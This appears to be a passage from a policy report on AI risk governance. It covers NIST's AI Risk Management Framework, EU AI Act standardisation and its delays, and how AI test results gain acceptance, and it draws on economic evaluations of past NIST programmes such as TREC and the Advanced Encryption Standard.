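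A vendor's update could later make the tool worse. The framework's Manage function calls for procedures to deal with such incidents, but NIST is still working out what they should be for AI. More than 400 people attended its workshop on the subject in May 2026. The future work listed in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, includes updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and dividing responsibilities more clearly among developers, deployers and users.

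### The test methods that Measure leaves out

To run its test, the hospital had to decide what "urgent" means. It might have counted patients who went to intensive care within a day, or asked a panel of doctors to judge. The same nurses with the same tool might miss 6% of urgent patients by one definition and 10% by the other. Two hospitals that chose different definitions could both complete every part of Measure without producing comparable results. The framework also doesn't specify how many patients to test, how to calculate the interval or how large a gap between groups is too large.

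NIST acknowledged in 2023 that experts had reached no consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk, and it has since published some methods separately. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update*, a March 2026 presentation, lists guides to benchmark testing and statistics (AI 800-2 and 800-3) and to monitoring AI systems after release (AI 800-4). Schlenoff, who works on robotics standards, noted in a 2026 keynote for the American National Standards Institute that no consensus standards yet exist for AI agents.

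An organisation can therefore do most of Govern and Map with the framework and some effort, but the quality of the available tests limits its work on Measure. The AI RMF is more valuable alongside NIST-funded research on test methods than as a substitute for it.

### Profiles for particular uses

A profile adapts the framework to a sector, a technology or a single organisation. The triage hospital could write a "current" profile, in which it relies on the vendor's accuracy figures, and a "target" profile, in which it tests the tool on its own patients every quarter. Comparing the two shows that the hospital lacks test records and someone to run the tests.

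NIST published a profile for generative AI on July 26, 2024, according to the agency's main *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The profile covers twelve kinds of risk and suggests actions for each. One of the risks is "confabulation", when a model confidently states something false. If the triage tool also summarized patients' notes, it might invent a symptom, and the hospital would need to check a sample of summaries against the notes. Only one of the twelve risks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, is mainly about catastrophe.

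The profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water, is at a much earlier stage. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note dated April 7, sets out what NIST wants the profile to cover. Operators need equipment that behaves predictably and fails safely, and much of it has to work with old machinery. One of the note's examples is a plant-monitoring system that detects conditions outside those it has been verified for. For instance, a water company that had tested its system only between 5 and 35 degrees Celsius would want a warning during a hard frost. The company would still need a test of how often the warning works.

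On September 30, 2026, NIST still listed the profile as a concept note. US infrastructure operators are adopting AI without waiting for it, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that they are doing so faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

### The revision of version 1.0

NIST planned from the start to update the framework, with a formal review by 2028. The White House brought the work forward in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, when it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In March 2026 NIST listed a revised framework among its coming work. It also describes the revision as in progress in its online resource centre, where it publishes the text section by section.

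The request affects little of the framework's measurement content. None of the 72 subcategories contains the word "misinformation" or "climate". The closest matches are a category on workforce diversity, a call for demographic diversity among the people who study a system's context, and a subcategory on the environmental impact of training models. The triage hospital could still do almost everything described above without them.

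The hospital would lose more if NIST also cut the separate subcategory on fairness and bias, which gives it a reason to calculate the miss rate for patients who use interpreters. That rate is useful medical information regardless of anyone's views on diversity policy.

### Evidence of use and credit in law

NIST publishes examples of organisations that use the framework, but these organisations chose to be included, so the examples are a poor guide to how common its use is. Surveys of adoption are also hard to interpret, because a firm that worked through all 72 subcategories and one that only copied the four headings onto a slide could both truthfully say they use the framework.

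A contract that only requires a supplier to "follow the AI RMF" has a similar weakness. The triage hospital would get more protection from a clause requiring the vendor to announce every update and keep the miss rate below 8% on an agreed test.

State legislators have given the framework some legal weight. Colorado's 2024 AI act required companies that use AI for consequential decisions about consumers to take reasonable care. A company could demonstrate this with a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

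That provision never came into force. Legislators postponed the act, and on May 14, 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law does not require a risk management programme. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* calls the old standards vague, while EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* to the loss of "important safety and testing requirements".

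Texas went further in one respect, because its law took effect on January 1, 2026 (Texas Legislature). If the state's attorney general seeks a penalty or an injunction, a company's defences include showing that it substantially complied with the "most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or with another recognised risk framework, or that it discovered the violation through its own testing (DLA Piper, 2025).

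The testing defence rewards measurement directly. The framework defence is harder to apply, since a court would have to decide what substantial compliance means for guidance that has no pass mark. Because the Texas law refers to the latest version of NIST's profile, NIST can change what counts as a defence there by editing it.

A voluntary document can also gain legal weight without a statute. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could treat another NIST document, the Cyber AI Profile, as a benchmark of diligence. The same could happen to the AI RMF, although a law firm's prediction about a different document is weak evidence that it will.

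In some industries, companies would manage AI risk without NIST's help. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has its own guide, which tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and to expect stronger controls where a failure would do more damage (OCC, 2026). A simple program that can move money may therefore need closer supervision than a sophisticated one that only drafts memos. Banks already have risk departments to apply this advice, so the AI RMF probably adds less for them than for a software company that has never had a risk department.

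### Common vocabulary or extra paperwork?

Supporters expect the framework to lower transaction costs, the costs of negotiating and checking a deal. Sheh and Stanley want the infrastructure profile to make definitions consistent across sectors and help operators explain their requirements to suppliers.

Suppose the triage vendor sells to 200 hospitals, and each sends its own safety questionnaire. If each questionnaire takes 40 hours to answer, the vendor spends 8,000 hours. If every hospital asked the same questions in the same terms, the vendor could prepare one set of answers in 40 hours and spend five hours adapting it for each customer, for a total of 1,040 hours. At $100 an hour, the vendor would save nearly $700,000 on one product.

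However, NIST prescribes no template for profiles, so the vendor could still receive 200 different questionnaires, all organised under the AI RMF's headings of Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. To get the full saving, the hospitals would have to agree on one questionnaire, which shared terms should make easier.

Critics can reply that the framework produces paperwork without improving AI. If the triage hospital spends five hours on each of the 72 subcategories, at $100 an hour, the work costs $36,000. If 1,000 organisations do the same, they spend $36 million, which does not appear in NIST's budget but has to be included in any estimate of the framework's net value. NIST concedes that using the AI RMF will not by itself give organisations the right incentives, and a vendor could write many policies without improving its tool.

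The critics are right about records that nobody acts on, but the hospital acted on its list of risks. It tested the tool separately on patients with interpreters and changed how it used the tool because of the result. The framework produces more of this useful paperwork when good tests are available.

### Does adoption improve results?

In 2023 NIST promised to evaluate whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy and to develop ways of measuring this. Its March 2026 presentation lists the revised framework as upcoming work but doesn't list an evaluation of the original. Neither that presentation nor the agency's main page on the framework reports a measured link between adopting the framework and having fewer failures.

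It would be difficult to show that adopting the framework reduces failures. Careful organisations are more likely to adopt it, so they might have fewer failures than others even if it did nothing. Adopters also look harder for incidents, so they could record more failures while having fewer. A fairer study would assign hospitals at random to adopt the framework or carry on as before, and give them all the same triage test.

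Even a randomized study could miss a worthwhile effect. Suppose each urgent patient whom the nurses miss costs the hospital $20,000 in extra treatment. The $36,000 of paperwork pays for itself if it prevents two of the 200 misses a year, which would lower the miss rate from 8% to 7.92%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small, researchers would need about 1.8 million urgent patients in each group. They would do better to look for larger effects, such as an increase in how often adopters find out before installation that a tool works badly for some of their patients.

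## How standards, accreditation and certification make test results acceptable to others

When a hospital finds that a triage tool works badly for some patients, other hospitals can use the finding only if they trust its methods. In older industries, organisations can rely on strangers' results because of conformity assessment, which means checking that a product or organisation meets a standard, by testing, inspection or certification. AI has only parts of this system so far.

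### From a test method to an accepted claim

Suppose a vendor says its transcription system gets 97% of drug names right on busy wards, and wants hospitals in several countries to believe it. A documentary standard has to specify how to make the recordings, what counts as an error and how to state the uncertainty. A laboratory independent of the vendor then runs the test. Few hospitals can judge whether a laboratory is competent, so an accreditation body examines the laboratory's staff, methods and past results for them. A certifier can compare the laboratory's report with a requirement, say 95% of drug names, and issue a certificate if the system meets it. A hospital abroad can rely on that certificate if its own authorities recognise the accreditation body.

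If the standard allows testing on recordings made in a quiet office, the certificate will be weak evidence of how well the system works on a busy hospital ward, even if the laboratory, accreditation body and certifier all do their jobs properly.

A 2008 regulation sets the EU's requirements for accreditation, and in February 2026 the European Commission issued a decision on the standards that support it. An accreditation body could check AI laboratories by sending ten of them the same reference model and recordings. If nine report scores of about 97% and the tenth reports 91%, the tenth probably has a faulty set-up.

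### Who should pay for what

Qureshi and colleagues class calibration as a public good and product testing as a private one. Most of the revenue comes from the private side. Testing, inspection and certification bring in about £14 billion a year in the UK, some 56 times as much as calibration services.

Private measurement depends on public laboratories. Qureshi and colleagues report a model in which losing the national laboratories would make measurements about 3.1% more uncertain, and factories would wrongly scrap good products about two-thirds more often. A change this small can have such a large effect only where these mistakes are rare. For example, if a factory scraps a good part only when the measurement is off by at least four standard deviations, the error rate would rise from about 6 to 10 in 100,000.

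The distinction between calibration and testing applies less well to AI than to bolts. Testing one batch of bolts provides little information about the next batch, but copies of an AI model are identical, so a test of one copy applies to the rest unless the hosting company has altered the model. When NIST's AI centre assessed GLM-5.2, any company thinking of downloading the model could use the results. Testing a single product can therefore be close to a public good if the product has many users and the tester publishes the results.

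| AI activity | Main beneficiaries | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a method for counting drug-name errors | All vendors and hospitals | The public |
| Publishing a reference model with an established score | All testers | The public |
| Building a sealed test | Everyone who reads the scores | The public |
| Running a vendor's latest version through that test | Mostly the vendor | The vendor |
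| Assessing a popular open model and publishing the results | All its users | The public |
| Testing a chatbot on one law firm's files | The law firm | The law firm |
| Auditing how one company manages AI | The company and its customers | The company |

When vendors pay for their own tests, the laboratory has a reason to be lenient. Accreditation weakens that incentive, because a laboratory that loses its accreditation may lose most of its customers.

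### Certifying a company or certifying a model

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by two international standards organisations, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records that govern how it develops or uses AI. The standard covers some of the same topics as the AI RMF, but under ISO/IEC 42001 an auditor decides whether to certify the company.

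Suppose two triage vendors both have the certificate, but nurses using one vendor's tool miss 6% of urgent patients and nurses using the other's miss 12%. Both vendors may deserve the certificate, since both may test their tools, keep records and act on complaints. A hospital therefore can't use the certificate to choose between the two tools.

A certificate of the tool's performance would help with that choice, but it would cover only one version under stated conditions. If the vendor released an update every month and each test cost €20,000, keeping the certificate current would cost €240,000 a year. An auditor of the management system can check whether the vendor retests its tool after each update, a practice that lasts longer than any one version. A hospital would do well to ask for both the management certificate and the latest test result.

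A company can more easily get a certificate for managing AI well than an internationally agreed measurement of how well its AI works, because the standards for certifying management are further along than those for testing. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as published, along with ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for certifiers. Standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks are also published. But a series on testing AI, a standard on measuring the performance of common types of system, and guidance on designing certification schemes were still in development.

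### How harmonised standards work under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to rank job applicants. Most of the risks from these systems would remain even if AI turned out to be easy to align, because a hiring system can do exactly what its developer intended and still reject good applicants.

The Act states its duties in general terms, and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. According to the European Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard, checks the result, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a provider that meets the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means it is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. A provider can use another method, but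 must then show that it meets those duties.

For most uses on the Act's own high-risk list, including hiring, providers assess their own systems. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Each body may assess only the kinds of system it is designated to assess.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations responsible, missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025, partly because experts disagreed. In 2024 the Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that experts often struggled to agree on which new standards to write and what they should cover. More public money could have paid for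 research on test methods and for experts' time, but would not have settled those disagreements.

The committee doing the work, JTC 21, had published 18 documents by July 2026 and had 35 in development. Only one, a standard for a provider's quality management system, has given providers a presumption of conformity under the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The committee sent out CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) for comment in May. Catalogue entries give forecasts for the cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, and the logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*.

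| Subject | Latest known position in 2026 | Forecast publication |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | In force as a harmonised standard | Published July 2026 |
| Risk management | Draft out for comment in May | Not given |
| Cybersecurity | Draft out for comment in May | January 2027 |
| Logging | Draft out for comment in May | May 2027 |
| Bias, datasets, accuracy of computer vision | In development | Not given |

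CEN-CENELEC's quality management standard gives providers a clear way to meet one article of the Act, but it doesn't set a method for measuring whether a hiring system ranks applicants accurately or fairly. The announcement's claim that "This standard changes everything" therefore overstates its effect.

A company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot use it instead. The Commission judged that standard unsuitable because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. A hiring system that unfairly rejects applicants might pose little risk to its developer's business but a serious risk to the applicants. The Commission's objection is reasonable, but companies selling worldwide may now have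 to satisfy two overlapping management standards.

### What the delay did to the Act

The high-risk rules were due to begin applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring. For AI in products such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. The regulation cites late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

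The new dates leave little room for further delay. The Commission took about three months to give the quality management standard legal effect after its adoption. If the logging standard comes out at the end of May 2027 and the Commission takes as long again, providers will have about three months to use it before the rules for hiring systems begin.

As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for harmonised standards for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, so none are being prepared. These are the models that buyers most often compare by benchmark score. The Commission points their developers to a code of practice instead, which doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

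### Recognising results from other countries

Under a 1999 arrangement between national metrology institutes, each member country has one designated institute for its national standards. The institutes measure the same object in turn and compare their results, which gives each institute grounds to accept the others' calibration certificates.

AI has a newer and looser group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the EU. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since moved its focus to the science of evaluation, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a statement from the UK's AI institute, AISI.

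In February 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science set out what its members agreed on about running automated evaluations and what they had yet to settle. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary" and says it reflects much of the American centre's own work, including the draft guide to benchmark testing. After a meeting in Seoul, the network turned some of this into a best-practice guide on evaluating large language models, dated July 2026.

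| | Metrology institutes' arrangement | AI measurement network |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 1999 | 2024 |
| What members agree on | That their standards are equivalent | Good practice and open questions |
| What they accept from one another | Calibration certificates | No equivalent certificate |
| Effect for a company | Its gauges need no recalibration abroad | Its testers can follow a common guide |

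The network could move towards recognition by having all ten members test the same version of a model on the same questions. The choice of questions could then not explain a difference between two institutes' scores. Any gap larger than the usual variation between runs would come from how the institutes ran or marked the test, and they could look for the cause.

Even then, countries would find it easier to agree on test methods than to accept each other's results. A kilogram has the same mass in Kenya and Korea, but an AI system may transcribe doctors' speech far more accurately in one country than in the other. Governments also have competing aims. NIST says its centre will use the network to advocate for US interests, and China, where GLM-5.2 comes from, is not a member.

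### Do the savings cover the costs?

Suppose a vendor sells a diagnostic tool in ten countries, and each requires its own €50,000 test, for a total of €500,000. If nine of the countries accepted the tenth's test and each added only a €10,000 check on local patients, the total would fall to €140,000. These figures are invented. The EU's 2026 regulation similarly calls for standards that would help companies subject to both the AI Act and existing product laws avoid unnecessary duplicate testing and paperwork.

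*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. At the higher figure, a vendor with 200 hospital customers has to recover €202 from each, while one with five has to recover €8,080. If compliance spares each hospital three hours of its own checks, at €100 an hour, the larger vendor's customers save €60,000 in total and the smaller vendor's save €1,500. The savings therefore exceed the cost of compliance only for the larger vendor's tool, even if the two tools are equally good.

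But those are costs of complying with the law, and a good standard can lower them. Without one, each provider has to work out for itself what the law requires, and the 2026 regulation cites the risk of higher costs as a reason for the delay. The regulation also extends a simpler form of quality management to all small and medium-sized firms, which should reduce the larger vendor's advantage.

Established companies can also gain by helping to write the standards. If an expert spends 30 days a year on a committee for three years, at €800 a day, the employer pays €72,000. That is easy for a large developer to afford but often too much for a start-up. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards and that the public can't find out who the experts represent.

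The Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts in a 2025 survey. An association of small businesses also leads the working group on risk and quality management. This counts against the claim that large companies control everything, but a headcount doesn't measure influence, and an "independent" consultant may have a large developer as a client. The Commission holds no official figures. The European Ombudsman asked it for more transparency on November 27, 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the experts' affiliations would take little effort and let outsiders check both sides' claims.

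Finishing standards too soon is also a danger. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced that AI standards could skip the final vote if the earlier round of comments went well. The committee would deal with those comments in the next version, so the first version could be published with faults that reviewers had already pointed out. A fault in a harmonised standard does more damage than one in a voluntary guide, because a company that uses the faulty test gets legal protection, while one that uses a better test has to justify it.

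Waiting for AI to stop changing so quickly isn't a good alternative. Jesse Dunietz, who works on AI standards at NIST, said in May 2026 that experts had barely worked out how to evaluate older predictive systems when AI agents arrived, and that organisations still use the older systems widely (GovCIO Media, *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, 2026). A standard for software that reads scans or scores loan applications could therefore be useful for years, even if it came late. A detailed test for today's agents, however, might be out of date before the committee finished it.

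## What earlier public measurement programmes returned

Most shared AI tests are too new for anyone to know what they have saved their users, but some older measurement programmes have run for decades. The closest precedent is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST started in 1992 to test software that searches text. It gave researchers shared data, tasks and scoring, much as an AI benchmark does. NIST later hired RTI International, a research institute, to estimate what the programme was worth. The resulting report, *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), put its benefits at three to five times its cost.

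### How to test a search system

A search system takes a query, such as "lawsuits over asbestos in schools", and returns a list of documents. Researchers test it with a test collection, which consists of documents, queries, and people's judgements of which documents are relevant to each query.

The two basic measures are precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system returns. Suppose 20 documents in the collection are relevant to the asbestos query. A system that returns 10 documents, 8 of them relevant, has a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%. If it returned 100 documents and 16 were relevant, its recall would double to 80% but its precision would fall to 16%. A lawyer who needs to find as many of the relevant documents as possible might prefer the longer list.

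Many TREC tests combine the two measures in a score that is higher when a system puts relevant documents near the top. The tester works out the precision at each relevant document in the list and averages the results. If a query has three relevant documents and the system ranks them 1st, 3rd and 6th, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3, or 0.72. If it ranks them 4th, 5th and 6th, the average is (1/4 + 2/5 + 3/6)/3, or 0.38. The system's overall score is the mean across all the queries.

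Judging which documents are relevant takes the most work. The first TREC collection had about 750,000 documents. At 30 seconds a document, one person would need 6,250 hours, or about three years of full-time work, to judge them all for a single query. TREC avoided this with pooling, a method the researcher Karen Spärck Jones had proposed in the 1970s. Judges look only at the top 100 documents from each competing system. With 25 systems, that is at most 2,500 documents per query, or about 21 hours of work. But a relevant document outside the pool counts as irrelevant, so a later system that finds it gets no credit.

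TREC's timetable also protected the test from leaks. NIST sent out each year's queries in early summer and collected the results in August. The judges, often former intelligence analysts, decided which documents were relevant only after that, so nobody could train a system on the answers in advance. After the annual workshop, NIST published the queries and judgements, and anyone could use them to develop new systems.

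### What TREC changed

Before TREC, the largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. In the late 1980s Gerard Salton, a leading search researcher, lobbied the online database company DIALOG to adopt some of his statistical methods. DIALOG was reluctant because nobody had tested them on a large collection, so it could not tell whether better searches would justify the cost of installing them. Researchers had wanted a larger collection since 1975 but could not get funding to build one.

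The US military's research agency, DARPA, paid for a dataset for its own programme, and Donna Harman of NIST persuaded the agency to share it. Twenty-five organisations took part in the first Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), and 117 in 2005. IBM and Microsoft often took part, though more than half of the organisations were universities.

Search systems improved quickly. One team of TREC participants ran successive years' systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. The team's own system had improved by 20 to 25% a year. Using the same collection made the years comparable, but the collection's answers were public by then, so some of the gain may have come from tuning systems to them. The comparison also can't show how much systems would have improved without TREC.

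Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said that TREC "revitalized research on information retrieval". He also told Rowe and colleagues that a formula from a TREC paper became the basis of Inktomi, an early web search engine. But he said TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s because its collections did not keep up with the amount of data search companies used. By the end of that decade, the popular search engines claimed to index 20 billion pages or more.

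TREC's individual tests also varied in usefulness. Of the US researchers who had used the original text-search test, 77% rated it very important to their work, compared with 16% of those who had used the spam-filter test.

### Asking users what it was worth

NIST and its partners gave TREC's data away or charged a modest fee, so sales figures could not measure how much users valued it. Rowe and colleagues considered asking researchers what they would have spent without it, but many found this hard to estimate, and some said they would have done different research. The team therefore used contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state what something is worth to them. Economists often use it for things without a market price, such as clean air.

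The survey drew 404 responses, but the estimate of benefits uses only the 93 from people who said they worked for US organisations. Of those 93, 28 worked for companies and 61 for universities.

The survey software calculated an opening dollar figure from the size of the respondent's research group and the number of years it had used TREC, then asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much. It followed a "yes" with a higher figure and a "no" with a lower one. For a company with ten search researchers and ten years of use, the opening figure would be $9.3 million, followed by $12.2 million after a "yes" or $5.7 million after a "no".

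Rowe and colleagues then added up the answers. They also made a second estimate that included organisations that had not responded, assuming that these gained as much per dollar of research spending as respondents did. A benefit-cost ratio divides a programme's discounted benefits by its discounted costs. Discounting gives later years less weight, here by 7% a year.

| 1991 to 2009, in 2009 dollars | Respondents only | Including other organisations |
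|---|---|---|
| Benefits to companies | $90 million | $126 million |
| Benefits to universities and laboratories | $15 million | $27 million |
| Total benefits | $105 million | $153 million |
| Total benefits, discounted | $53 million | $81 million |
| Total costs, discounted | $16 million | $16 million |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 3.35 | 5.07 |

Before discounting, TREC cost about $29 million. NIST paid $11 million of this, and DARPA and other government agencies, including intelligence agencies, paid most of the rest. Participants spent another $1 million on fees and travel. One sentence in the study gives the cost as $41.7 million, but the yearly figures add up to $29 million, and the ratios are based on those. If the higher figure were correct, the ratios would be about 2.4 and 3.6.

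The stated values are the weakest part of the estimate. The team recruited respondents through mailing lists for TREC and for search researchers, so people who valued TREC were more likely to answer, as Rowe and colleagues acknowledge. The team also told invitees that the most important reason to take part was to help TREC plan its future, and respondents could give a high value without having to pay anything. Their answers may also have stayed close to the opening figure, a known problem with this kind of survey.

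The estimate also depends heavily on a few large answers. Thirteen respondents at US search and software companies gave values from $0.1 million to $27.6 million. If the largest was included in the total unchanged, it made up about a quarter of the $105 million, and without it the lower ratio would be about 2.5.

Other choices made the ratios too low. The lower ratio assumes that organisations that did not respond gained nothing. Both ratios leave out the benefits to foreign organisations, which used the same data, and to everyone who uses a search engine. On balance, TREC probably repaid its cost, but the survey can't show whether it returned twice that cost or ten times as much.

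Survey respondents also estimated what a year of identical services from another organisation would be worth. The US estimates totalled $5.2 million, about three times TREC's yearly cost of $1.7 million. Fees could have covered TREC's costs if users had paid these amounts, but people may not pay what they say they would, especially if they can read the published results for free.

Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) later tried to measure TREC's effect on performance without asking anyone to put a value on it. In *Information about Information*, they found that research organisations that used TREC's resources had better search performance than others, though stronger research groups may have been more likely to use TREC. All three had also worked on the RTI study, so the paper isn't an independent check.

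### The 3.15 billion hours

Rowe and colleagues also calculated that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours using search engines between 1999 and 2009 than the roughly 8.6 billion they did spend. Neither ratio includes this figure. It is based on survey respondents' estimates that people could find what they wanted 215% faster at the end of that period than at the start, and that TREC was responsible for 32% of the improvement.

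At $10 an hour, that time would be worth $31.5 billion, or roughly $11 billion after discounting. Including it would raise the ratio to about 700, but the team left it out because both percentages were highly subjective and because people with worse search engines might have searched less.

Varian's criticism is another reason for caution, because about 88% of the search hours came in 2003 or later, when TREC had already fallen behind the web search companies. TREC's work from the 1990s could still have improved those companies' products, but search researchers' guesses can't measure how much it contributed.

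### Comparing public with private provision

Every benefit-cost ratio depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the programme. One approach is to compare the new technology with the old one, as the economist Zvi Griliches did in the 1950s to value research on hybrid corn. But if seed companies would have developed hybrid corn on their own, this approach credits the government with benefits that farmers would have had anyway.

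Link and Scott (2012), in *The Theory and Practice of Public-Sector R&D Economic Impact Analysis*, reviewed 17 NIST studies and set out an alternative way to measure a public programme's benefit. The evaluator estimates what industry would have spent to replace the programme, then adds the value industry would have lost because the replacement was worse.

Suppose NIST spends $2 million on a test method that is worth $50 million to industry. The ratio then depends on what industry would have done without NIST:

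| Without NIST, industry would have | Benefit of the programme | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Done nothing | $50 million | 25 |
| Spent $4 million on a method worth $40 million | $4 million + $10 million = $14 million | 7 |
| Spent $6 million on an equally good method | $6 million | 3 |

In the last case, the ratio means only that NIST did the work for a third of what it would have cost industry. A ratio below 1 would mean industry could have done it more cheaply. Link and Scott found the mixed case in the middle row was the most common.

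The method can overstate benefits if evaluators count spending that would never have happened. If the test method were worth only $3 million to industry, companies would have no reason to pay $6 million to replace it, so the benefit would be at most $3 million. In interviews about TREC, many companies said that without it they would have spent whatever it took to develop equally good products on the same schedule. Some of them might instead have bought a competitor's data, shared the cost or accepted a worse product.

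The estimated return also depends on when someone else would have started a similar programme. Rowe and colleagues assumed that without NIST there would have been no programme like TREC, although they thought that another government agency might eventually have started one. If a foreign agency had done so in 2000 and shared everything with American users, only the benefits up to 1999 would be attributable to TREC, about $59 million of the $153 million. The benefit-cost ratio, before discounting, would fall from 5.1 to 2.0.

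### How 16 studies produce a mean of 47

NIST (2009) lists 16 impact studies of its laboratory programmes in a table that it later extended to 2010. The mean benefit-cost ratio is 47, but the median is only 8.5. Eleven of the ratios lie between 4 and 21, with a mean of 7.5. The other five are much higher:

| Programme | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| Role-based access control (2010 study) | 249 |
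| Reference materials for sulphur in fossil fuels | 113 |
| Role-based access control (2001 study) | 109 |
| Data encryption standards | 102 |
| Simulation of fires in buildings | 101 |

These five account for 89% of the sum of the ratios. Two of them are studies of the same programme, on rules that give employees access to computer files according to their jobs. Leaving both out would lower the mean from 47 to 29. TREC appears in the table with a ratio of 5, the higher of its two estimates.

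Averaging ratios also ignores the size of the programmes. If a $1 million programme returns $249 million and a $100 million programme returns $400 million, their ratios are 249 and 4, and the mean is 126.5. But together they cost $101 million and return $649 million, a ratio of 6.4. Someone deciding on NIST's whole budget would need the combined ratio, which requires each programme's costs and benefits.

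NIST says it chose programmes for study because they seemed to have had an impact on industry. It still considers the studies a good indicator of its economic impact because they cover many technologies and industries, but that variety doesn't remove the bias from choosing programmes that already looked successful. If the programmes nobody studied cost four times as much in total as the ones in the table and returned nothing, a ratio of 8.5 for the studied programmes would fall to 1.7 for all of them together. The unstudied programmes surely returned something, but we can't estimate how much from the table.

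The mean also depends on which studies are included. Link and Scott include studies from another part of NIST, and one of these, on bone grafts, has a ratio of 5,400. Adding it to NIST's 16 studies would raise the mean from 47 to 362 but the median only from 8.5 to 9, so the median is a better guide to a typical study.

Some of the individual ratios are also uncertain. NIST gives 7 for the laser calibration study and 102 for the data encryption study, while Link and Scott give 11.3 and 145, probably because the original studies gave ranges. None of the 17 studies that Link and Scott reviewed has a statistical confidence interval, often because so few people supplied data. A study of radioactive medicines had only seven respondents, although they represented every US manufacturer in the programme.

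Evaluators also differed in whether they counted benefits only for the companies that used NIST's work directly or included those companies' customers. Link and Scott argue that the omissions make the ratios conservative, and they warn against using them to rank programmes. In *Methods for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Government R&D*, Tassey (2003) had already complained that there was no generally accepted approach and that assessments of similar projects gave widely different results.

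Including the omitted benefits would raise the ratios of the programmes that NIST studied. But those programmes may not be typical, so even conservative estimates for each one can overstate the returns of the agency as a whole.

### The encryption standard and its ratio of 1,976

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the mid-1990s the US government's Data Encryption Standard was nearing the end of its useful life, and NIST organised an open competition to replace it. The competition produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which is free for anyone to use and has been adopted by many private companies.

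Under contract to NIST, Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018) assessed the programme in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*. MeriTalk reports an estimated economic impact of $250 billion over 20 years. The most conservative benefit-cost ratio was 29 and the ratio for the whole economy was 1,976, so the result changes by a factor of 68 depending on who is counted.

The study uses the counterfactual method. According to CyberScoop's *NIST estimates $250 billion economic impact from its encryption standard*, the evaluators asked what industry would have spent to develop and adopt a strong replacement for the standard without NIST's support. They surveyed organisations that use encryption and companies that build it into products.

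The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who helped design one of the losing entries in NIST's competition, doubts this counterfactual. He argues in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2019) that people would have accepted and used other available algorithms. If so, industry would not have had to develop a replacement from scratch. He still agrees that the benefits of a single trusted standard exceed its cost by orders of magnitude.

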